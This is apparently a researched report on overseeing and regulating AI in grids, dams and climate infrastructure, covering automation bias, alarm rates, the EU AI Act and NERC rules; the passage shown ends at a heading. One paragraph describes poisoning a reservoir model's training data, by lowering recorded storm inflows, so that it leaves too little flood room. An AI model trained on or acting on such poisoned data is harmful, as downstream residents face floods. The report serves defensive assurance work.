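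False alarms limit how sensitive these checks can be. If a gauge develops a fault on one day in 1,000, a monitor that catches every fault but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of normal days produces about ten false alarms for each real one. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare false alarms with the frequency of real faults, and warn that false alarms distract operators and cause further mistakes. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant automatically returns to a system without AI.

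Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a new model whose failure rate nobody has measured. If the old version completed 2,000 demands without a failure, the count for the new one still starts at zero. The new model can behave differently even when the training method stays the same, as happened with the four copies of the climate emulator ACE2. The owner should therefore repeat the offline, simulator and hardware tests, including every case that an earlier version got wrong. The new version should then run in shadow mode beside the old one, which should remain available in case the new one does badly. The owner should also repeat tests when something outside the model changes. For example, ECMWF's learned ensemble became less accurate when the physical model that supplied its starting conditions changed.

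Engineers also do not have to redesign separate protection whenever they retrain the controller. They still have to check that the new version does not trigger the protection more often.

An attacker can choose the exact input that causes the most harm, producing a failure that ordinary tests would almost never find. A clean record over 3,000 storms gives no upper limit on this risk, because those storms were not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. Attackers can also poison the training data. If they slightly lower the recorded inflow for several large storms, the next version of the model may learn to leave too little room in the reservoir. The owner can make this harder by keeping a protected copy of the records and comparing each new model with the last one on storms that never enter the training data.

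According to BSI, the draft scope of Part 1 of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves detailed countermeasures to security standards.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on these questions is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025). Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, including the national cyber-security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary. It has four principles:

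| Principle | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn the particular risks, buy or build systems with secure development methods, and train staff to check AI output and work without it |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask whether an established technology would do the job, protect operational data, and make suppliers disclose the AI in their products |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Assign responsibilities, include AI in existing security audits, and test systems before and after they enter service |
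| Embed safety and security practices into AI and AI-enabled OT systems | Monitor inputs and outputs, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan for AI failures |

Large language models (LLMs) can produce plausible but false answers, and CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). The guidance does not rule out other uses, such as summarising maintenance records for an engineer, although an invented reading in the summary could indirectly affect a safety decision.

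For passive systems, which only recommend, the agencies suggest putting each recommendation through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For active systems, they advise owners to limit how much the system controls without a person in the loop. Where AI does update the control logic, engineers should add points at which a person must step in. These points could come when a value crosses a safety threshold, when a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading, or when the equipment is about to change state. At a dam, the program might adjust an open gate but need approval to open a closed one. The next section examines whether people can do this job well.

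Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want owners to add AI failures to their safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the system. Staff also need to keep the skills for manual operation. The agencies advise training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

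To keep attackers out, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant. This works well when the system only gives advice. A system that moves a gate needs a way to send commands into the plant, so it cannot have the same protection.

The agencies admit several gaps. Current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary business computing, not operational technology (OT). Auditors may not be able to trace an AI decision, and AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. It is also not known whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

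The guidance also gives no target failure rates and no method for deciding when testing is complete, so an owner would still need something like IEC 61508 to turn its advice into a decision. Its fictional example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The only risk listed is that staff might replace a part too early. A missed failure would usually be worse, and an assurance case for the system would have to include it.

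Records of real failures would help owners choose which hazards to study, but the guidance describes no actual incident. The trials covered in the previous section recorded faults on real equipment. A home energy controller exceeded its limit on grid power, and early networks for cooling control failed to account for the actions they were supposed to evaluate. Researchers published those faults, but companies have less reason to publicise their own, so an absence of reported accidents would be weak evidence of safety. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to expect suppliers to tell them about any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

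## When human oversight works

Safety arguments for learned systems often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Under the joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies, owners should keep people involved in critical decisions, but their involvement makes a plant safer only if they have the time, information and skill to find an error.

### Three forms of oversight

People can oversee an automated system in three main ways. They can approve each action before it happens. They can supervise the system while it acts and intervene if something goes wrong. Or they can set its goals and limits in advance and let it choose individual actions within them. At a dam, for example, the owner and public authorities could decide the highest water level and largest release allowed, and engineers would build both limits into the controller.

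All three depend on the same five conditions, though each condition means something different in each case.

| Condition | Approving each action | Supervising | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check a proposal before the action is due | Enough to notice a fault and stop it before it does harm | Enough to test the limits before installation |
| Independent information | Evidence other than the system's own output | A separate measurement of the equipment | Tests that the developer did not choose |
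| Competence | Ability to judge a proposal | Ability to recognise a fault and run the equipment by hand | Knowledge of the hazards and of how the equipment fails |
| Authority to refuse | Freedom to reject a proposal without a penalty | Freedom to take over without asking a manager | Power to delay or cancel the installation |
| Workable alternative | Another plan that is ready to use | Manual control or a simpler automatic mode | An existing system that can stay in service |

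The need for independent information is easy to overlook. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), gives an example in which sensors show 58 MW flowing through a line while the grid model shows the line's circuit breakers as open. One of the two must be wrong. If a program bases its advice on the faulty record, and the operator checks the advice with software that uses the same record, the advice will pass the check.

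### How much time each case allows

Approval is possible only if

time to see + time to understand + time to check + time to act < time before harm

The time before harm varies enormously across climate infrastructure.

| Case | Time before harm | Most demanding form of oversight possible | Hardest condition to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid disturbance | Seconds | Limits set in advance | Time |
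| Congestion on a line | Minutes | Approval of each action | A second option if the first one fails |
| Dam release before a storm | Hours | Approval of each action | Independent information |
| Climate projection in a design standard | Years | Approval by a committee | Evidence of the outcome |

After a grid loses a large power station, protective equipment may start to disconnect customers within two or three seconds. Control-room data update only every 4 to 10 seconds, according to Choi and colleagues, so the operator's screen may still show a healthy grid when this happens. PNNL (2026) reports that data centres can disturb the grid even faster, by changing their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds. People cannot approve or supervise actions at these speeds, so engineers have to choose the limits and test the automatic response beforehand.

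Congestion leaves operators more time. Suppose a power line will overheat in 15 minutes. The operator might need 1 minute to see the alarm, 3 to understand it, 2 to test the program's proposed switching action with conventional software, 3 to agree on it with colleagues and 4 to have it carried out. The total is 13 minutes, so the operator has time to approve the action if the first proposal passes the test. If it fails, there is no time to start again, which is a reason for the program to offer several options at once.

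An operator with 12 hours' warning before a dam release can ask the weather service about the forecast, compare it with another one and consult a second engineer. Comparing the forecasts helps less if both start from the same faulty analysis of the atmosphere.

A committee that writes a design standard can spend years comparing climate models and inviting objections. It has more time than operators in a control room, but it can't yet check a projection for 2080 against the actual climate. Approval should therefore include a review date, so that engineers can change the standard before they build too many structures that depend on it.

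The right form of oversight can also change from day to day. If each check takes two minutes, one operator can properly check 30 proposals an hour. If a storm produces 100 an hour, the operator has 36 seconds for each, and approval becomes a formality. The owner should decide beforehand what happens when proposals arrive faster than the operator can check them, for example by letting the program take only actions within a narrow range.

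Supervision suits processes that need many small adjustments but go wrong slowly, such as pumping water into a large tank. It also requires people to watch a system that nearly always works and notice its rare failures, which they find difficult.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations without checking them adequately. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

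Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the second effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid, although both groups had instruments that showed the event.

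Wrong advice can also do more damage than no advice. In a simulated process-control task, researchers let people get used to a perfect diagnostic aid and then made it fail. Accuracy fell much further when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis than when it disappeared. Operators can see that they need to make the diagnosis themselves when the aid disappears, but a wrong diagnosis doesn't alert them to this.

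Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people less aware of what the system was doing and worse at their tasks when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

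Most of those studies took place in laboratories, so it is less clear how well the result applies to professional operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The operators used a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation, and the study found no support for the effect.

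Wickens and colleagues, including the researchers behind the original meta-analysis, reply that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A working aid should help an operator deal with a broken valve, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when the aid is wrong. The study also did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more detached as automation increased.

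The critique is convincing on the main point, but it doesn't establish the effect in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open. Tao's experiments on nuclear emergency procedures support part of their case. Operators who used more highly automated procedures performed better with less mental effort, but were less aware of the state of the plant.

### Loss of manual skill

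A person who supervises an automated system also gets less practice at the work the system does. If an automated controller needs a person to take over on one day in 1,000, and five crews share the work, each crew will take over about once every 14 years, probably in unusually difficult conditions.

Evidence from grid operators is scarce, so the best measurements come from other professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

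In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

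A grid operator would probably lose the ability to work out what is happening before losing the ability to operate a switch, so practice should include diagnosis. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator training of this kind that PNNL has run with four utilities. Trainers interrupted the exercise to ask operators what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next. PNNL's current course adds 12 hours of training in critical thinking. PNNL's separate AI training can have operators sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, so that they learn where the model tends to fail.

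### Why good alarms are usually false

Supervision often depends on an alarm to tell the person when to look. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 five-minute intervals, or about once in five weeks. A monitor detects 99 per cent of these events and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal intervals. In a million intervals, the results are:

| | Intervals | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
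| Dangerous event | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. The operator gets about three alarms a day and sees a real one every five weeks. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator spends 17 hours investigating alarms for every real event.

Operators learn from this experience to ignore the monitor, because dismissing an alarm saves ten minutes and is right 99 times out of 100. If they end up checking only one alarm in ten at random, the monitor and the operator together catch about 10 per cent of dangerous events, even though the monitor alone detects 99 per cent.

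A more sensitive monitor would barely help, because even if it detected every event, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent of normal intervals would make about half of all alarms real. Engineers could get a similar result by requiring two independent monitors of the original quality to agree, although this would reduce detection from 99 to 98 per cent. The second approach works only if the two monitors do not share a faulty sensor.

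In an emergency, operators may face the opposite problem, a flood of alarms that are mostly correct. Choi and colleagues estimate from the size of the network that a transmission operator in Texas gets about 1,000 alarms on an average day, and may have had more than 100,000 a day, or more than one a second, during the winter storm of February 2021. Many alarms in such a flood result from the same few faults, and the operator has to work out what those faults are.

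*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) argues that control rooms that keep adding alarms are reaching the limits of what operators can handle. Fallon reports that operators in PNNL's exercises also found alarms hard to manage, especially those who rotate between workstations, and recommends uniform terms and help files linked to each alarm.

Designers can also treat an operator's attention as a limited resource. In one round of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition, programs could warn a simulated operator when they had little confidence in their proposals. Each warning used part of a fixed attention budget, so a program that warned about everything soon had none left.

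### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The next section covers which infrastructure systems count as high-risk and when the duties begin.

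The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

The provider must then enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

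| The person must be able to | Example at a dam |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The operator knows the heaviest storm in the training data and can see when a forecast exceeds it |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Training exercises include bad recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen makes clear whether "20 per cent" is the chance of a flood or the size of the gate opening |
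| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | The operator can keep a gate closed without a manager's permission |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button hands the gate over to the old rule curve |

The last two duties need care when the system controls physical equipment. An operator can reverse a gate movement but cannot put back water that has already been released. A gate that stops half open may be unsafe if the river is rising, so the stop button has to switch off the program and start a fallback.

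Article 14 also requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but this rule does not apply to grids or dams. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover most of the five conditions for good oversight, but Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a person to respond or a share of errors that the person must catch, nor does it require a person to approve every action. A provider could give an operator clear information and a working stop button but too little time to use them. The oversight has to be tested to find out whether it is effective.

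### AI4REALNET and the TenneT trial

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded research project on human and AI control of power grids, railways and air traffic. The EU's official summary, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists three levels of control: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full control by a trustworthy AI. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*, from ZHAW, a Swiss university in the project, describes the most automated mode as still relying on human supervision and built-in safety rules.

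By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, and built programs that simulate failures and cyber-attacks. CORDIS lists no results from trials with operators. But the project also helped to fund a small study of GridOptions, a tool already in use at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. In that study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in the control room.

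The GridOptions tool proposes ways to prevent power line overloads up to 24 hours in advance. It shows the operator several strategies, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to make the operator compare options, because a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking.

All eight senior operators who use the tool took part. Each completed all 11 small tasks, though some operators needed help. Three operators then used the tool more freely. The scores below are out of 100.

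| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Ease of use | 92 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69 | 8 |

Two of the three operators who rated ease of use and workload were chosen because they had done very well in the tasks, so those scores may be too favourable. More importantly, the tool never gave poor advice during the test, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would catch its mistakes. A tool that is easy to use and involves almost no workload could even encourage operators to check its advice less.

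A better test would hide bad options among the good ones. If each of the eight operators saw five bad options and they caught all 40, the highest miss rate compatible with that result would be about 7 per cent, assuming the cases were independent.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to measure operators' performance in such tests. The method records how long an operator takes, how many changes they make to the grid and how far the grid remains outside its limits. It also uses a questionnaire to measure trust and variations in heart rate to indicate mental effort. Several measures are necessary because most grid problems have more than one good solution. So far, the team has reported a pilot with one participant.

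### Language-model assistants in the control room

Grid operators have to follow a lot of written material. North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages in 2023, according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The report describes NREL's design for an assistant that would let operators ask questions in ordinary language and get advice during an event.

In the 11-step design, the operator asks a question, and the system combines it with live grid data. A language model proposes actions, and the system tests them in a digital twin, a simulation of the grid based on current data. The operator can add complications, such as a communications failure, and run the simulation again. The system then removes options that would cause serious harm and shows the rest to the operator, who decides.

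NREL has published a test of only one much simpler task, matching equipment names in two grid models. The language model did in about a minute what normally takes staff several weeks, and a simulation based on its matches gave results very close to the original. This is useful, but it doesn't show that eGridGPT can give good advice in an emergency.

By June 2026, the team had built an alarm tool that runs on a utility's own computers. In *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), the project's lead engineer says the remaining obstacles include a lack of data to train on, extreme events missing from the AI's training data, and the difference between a model's probable answers and the exact laws of physics.

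In July 2026, PNNL and Amazon Web Services announced trials of another approach, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. They will run the trials in PNNL's research control room. Possible uses include deciding which power lines to switch off during a wildfire and keeping power flowing during a hurricane. PNNL has not yet announced any results.

A perfect score on a test of a narrower tool can mean little if the questions are too alike. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system turned all 64 test questions about past heat and cold events into correct database queries. The questions followed only two patterns, repeated for 16 regions and two types of event, and the paper says that freely worded questions need further study. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports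 that leading language models did poorly on harder questions for power engineers, though newer models have since replaced them.

One way to reduce errors is to let the language model choose the tools but not calculate the answer. Argonne National Laboratory uses this approach in GridMind, where all the numbers come from established software. The model can still choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs, so an operator who gets advice from any of these assistants should check that:

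- the data are recent, and the switches are really in the positions shown
- the assistant has identified the right line or substation
- the numbers come from a power-flow calculation, not from the language model
- the procedure it cites exists, is up to date and applies to this situation
- the grid would still meet the N-1 rule after the action

These assistants are easier to oversee in planning than in emergencies. An operator may have time for all five checks when planning tomorrow's maintenance, but not when a line is about to fail.

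The California Independent System Operator already uses language-model agents for planning. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which supplied the software, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents need under eight minutes each night to review more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service. Staff then make the final decisions.

According to the account, reviewing some 700 new requests a day takes about 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes per request. If staff still check every request as thoroughly as before, the agents save little time. If staff look closely only at the requests the agents flag, they will miss most of the problems the agents miss. Khuhro describes the human reviewers as a second line of defence against missed events but does not report how many problems the agents or the reviewers miss.

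### Does a person in the loop make a system safe?

A person can correct a system's errors but can also override it when it is right. Let p be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overrides. The combined error rate is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

Suppose the person catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct decisions. The effect depends on how good the system is:

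| System's error rate | Combined error rate | Effect of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45% | Errors fall by about 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.01% | Errors rise about tenfold |

An operator who makes a mediocre system much safer will make a very reliable one much less safe. The designers of the Maeslant barrier made a similar judgement when they let a computer decide when to close it. People can still be worth including if their wrong overrides do less harm than the system's errors. At a dam, for example, an unnecessary release usually does much less damage than a flood.

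Slow human responses can also do harm. If an automatic controller could disconnect a failing power line in a tenth of a second, requiring human approval first would let a local fault spread into a wider blackout.

The usual reply is that somebody must still be responsible. Choi and colleagues put a person at the end of eGridGPT's workflow partly because the program "is not legally accountable". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes the related moral argument that uncritical deference to a machine interferes with operators' agency and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. The paper suggests adding deliberate friction, such as a program that questions the operator's reasoning or presents evidence against a recommendation.

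People can still be responsible for a learned controller without approving its every action. As with the protective equipment on a power line, responsibility can rest with those who choose the controller's limits, accept the evidence for it and put it into service. When the controller acts within a fraction of a second, only they have had time to consider what it should do.

It would be unfair to move that responsibility to an operator who has ten seconds to approve an action that takes two minutes to check. The operator may also have little real freedom to refuse, because they would have to explain the consequences of rejecting good advice but could blame the program if they accepted bad advice.

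If operators have accepted all of a system's last 5,000 recommendations, either the recommendations were all good or nobody was checking them. Owners can find out which by giving operators a few deliberately bad recommendations in a simulator, without warning.

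## Which laws and regulators apply

Few laws require owners to test their operators with bad recommendations, though owners may do so voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for learned systems whose intended purpose makes them high-risk. The binding rules for North American grids apply to companies and equipment, whatever software they use. Public climate models mostly fall outside both the AI Act and the grid rules, and rely on scientific review instead.

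### The EU's critical-infrastructure category

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. It includes AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a cable car, that must be independently checked under EU product law.

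High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping and, under Article 14, allow for human oversight. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally certifies its own compliance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the high-risk category, though even the final version would not bind the courts. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, and the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure*, which gives the same examples as the draft, still referred readers to it in early September, and no final version appears to have followed.

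The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay gives standards bodies time to finish the standards that companies will use to comply. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the duties have not changed.

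A system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for public authorities to bring their existing systems into line, whereas Mondaq calls the deadline unclear. This uncertainty affects the many dams and water works that are publicly owned. It is also uncertain whether retraining counts as a significant change. A retrained model can have the same design as the old one and still make different mistakes.

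### The conditions in the draft guidelines

To be a safety component, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevent or limit physical harm to people or property. The European Commission lists six functions that qualify:

- detecting situations that could directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection that would be dangerous to ignore
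- preventing harm, for example by stopping equipment from starting when it behaves abnormally
- controlling or limiting possible harm
- reducing the consequences of a dangerous event, for example with a safe stop
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify, nor do systems used only for cyber-security. The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. A machine-learning gate controller with a separate float switch is therefore less likely to be high-risk than the same controller alone. This gives owners a reason to add protection, but it may also exempt the controller's provider from the record-keeping and oversight duties.

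The infrastructure must also be on the list. Water supply covers drinking water and waste water. Electricity supply includes generation, transmission, distribution, storage and demand response (paying customers to change their consumption), but not the nuclear parts of power stations.

Finally, a member state must have identified the organisation that uses the system as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same program can therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. A supplier may not know which customers are critical entities, because critical entities do not have to disclose their status. The Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that customers can require this by contract without giving a reason.

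The draft's main examples are:

| Infrastructure | Inside the category | Outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown; cameras and radar that protect a site | Demand forecasts; early warnings of outages; forecasts of grid imbalances |
| Water | Pressure sensors; predictions of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | None given |
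| Gas | None given | Maintenance predictions for pipelines with separate safety systems |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can detect problems but not act on them |
| Road traffic | Traffic-light control; a link between water levels and lock management | Traffic analysis that does not trigger any changes |
| Digital | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predictions of network load |

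Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. A program that finds anomalies in grid data is in the category if it supports decisions about critical functions, but outside it if it enriches operators' decisions by giving them anomalies to check. A single product could easily fit both descriptions. Detecting a need for maintenance is one of the six safety functions, yet both maintenance programs in the examples are outside the category, because other safeguards would still work if the programs failed.

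The draft is also ambiguous about human involvement. The Commission states that adding a person cannot change a system's purpose, and so cannot by itself take the system out of the category. A provider can cite a person's role only to claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a minor task. However, the Commission excludes the outage-warning program partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the control room more options. Suppliers could conclude that they can avoid the category by leaving the last step to an operator, even one with no time to check.

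The focus on direct physical harm also leaves out some serious failures. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but excludes such forecasts because the link to harm is indirect. Yet losing power can kill people. Texas's health department attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of homes lost electricity.

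### Four systems at the boundary

The table applies the conditions to four systems, assuming that each user is a critical entity.

| System | Directly protects the infrastructure? | Listed infrastructure? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | No | Yes | Outside |
| Water-leak detector | Depends on its purpose | Yes | Either |
| Automatic grid protection | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
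| Climate emulator for flood-defence heights | No | No | Outside |

A load forecaster predicts how much electricity customers will use, and the Commission excludes it from the high-risk category because other systems handle the core safety functions. That could change if a grid company connected the forecast to a second AI program that disconnects customers automatically, because the Commission treats linked components with a shared high-risk purpose as one system. Under the Act, a company that gives a product a new, high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties.

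Whether the leak detector is high-risk depends on why the water company uses it. A program that finds slow leaks to save water and money is probably not high-risk, because it optimises the network. A program that detects a sudden loss of pressure, which can let dirty water into the pipes or flood a street, resembles the pressure sensor that the Commission treats as high-risk. If a separate alarm would catch the same burst, the case for calling the detector high-risk is weaker.

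Automatic grid protection is the clearest case. A learned program that disconnects an overheating line limits physical damage without human intervention, so it matches several of the six functions. A conventional relay that follows only rules written by engineers is not an AI system under the Act. The software that closes the Maeslant barrier probably isn't one either, although it has more authority than most learned systems.

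The climate emulator could affect more people than the other three. Suppose each extra 60 cm of flood wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood by a factor of ten, and the emulator understates future storms enough to make the wall 20 cm too low. A flood is then about 2.2 times (10^(20/60)) as likely each year as the engineers intended. A wall designed for the worst storm in 1,000 years would protect the city only against the worst storm in about 460 years.

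The emulator is still outside the category. It informs the wall's design years before anyone builds it, so it does not directly protect anything, and flood defence is not on the list of infrastructure. Product law works best when an investigator can trace harm back to a faulty product. Flood damage would be hard to trace to the emulator because the outcome also depends on scientists, engineers, a public authority, a budget and several decades of weather.

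The list also leaves out a learned program that closes a storm surge barrier. Such a program would directly protect a city, but a barrier supplies neither drinking water nor electricity. The nearest example in the draft is the link between water levels and locks, which counts because it protects roads. A hydropower dam can be inside the category because it generates electricity, so a flood-control program might be high-risk at the dam but not at the barrier. The barrier program could still be high-risk through product law, and the Commission can add uses to Annex III if they pose a comparable risk.

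### How binding grid standards reach AI tools

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards can apply to a machine learning tool because of the job it does, even though NERC did not write them with such tools in mind.

The security standards apply to a computer system if its failure or misuse could harm the main grid within 15 minutes. A learned program that operates switches meets this test, while one that forecasts next week's demand normally does not. It is less clear whether an assistant that interprets alarms meets it, because the assistant's effect depends on how quickly operators act on its advice. The company classifies its own systems, and auditors can challenge the classification later.

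If a system is covered, the company must control who can reach it, install security updates, manage risks from suppliers, and authorise and record changes. The requirements are stricter for systems that could do more damage. The rules do not specify whether new learned weights count as a change to the software, although they can change the system's behaviour more than an ordinary update does. Other rules protect sensitive information, so an engineer may not be allowed to paste a detailed network map into an outside company's chatbot.

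The operating standards set results that transmission operators must achieve. Operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, keep it within its limits and employ certified control-room staff. They may use a machine-learning program for the assessment, but if it misses an overload, the operator is as responsible as if an employee had missed it.

NERC's rules for automatic protection would be harder to apply to learned systems. A remedial action scheme is equipment that responds to set conditions on the grid, for example by disconnecting a generator when a certain line fails. The regional reliability coordinator reviews a new scheme before it goes into service, and the owner must later test it periodically and investigate each time it operates. NERC's definition refers to predetermined conditions, which an engineer can list for the reviewer. A neural network's conditions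 for acting are spread over its weights, so its owner could not easily list them. An owner could avoid this problem by using a learned program only to advise on the settings of a conventional scheme.

These standards cover the main transmission grid but not local distribution, where many utilities are introducing AI. State commissions regulate most of that work. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) explains that these commissions also approve large investments and set retail prices, while FERC oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission. Other parties in a state commission's hearings can demand documents from a utility and question its claims.

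### Inquiries in New York and Connecticut

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* adds that utilities will report twice a year and that officials call the order one of the first of its kind in the country. The deadline is 16 November, and no filings appear to be public yet.

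The order covers much more than the European category. It defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so it includes the load forecaster and every kind of leak detector. New York's utilities already use AI to predict outages, inspect equipment and answer customers. Regulators worry about invented output, wrong settings, cyber-attacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

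However, each utility writes its own inventory, and the order does not require anyone to test the listed systems. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 53,000 decisions between reports. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs, so they may mainly help it identify what to examine more closely.

In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator for an extensive review of AI in electricity, gas and water systems. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they cited statements by the companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, they petitioned for details of each system, the rules for its use, the level of human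 oversight and information on outside suppliers.

The answers on oversight could be especially useful, because an entry such as "inflow forecasting" does not show whether a person acts on the output. But the regulator still has to decide whether to grant the petition.

### Working out afterwards what a system did

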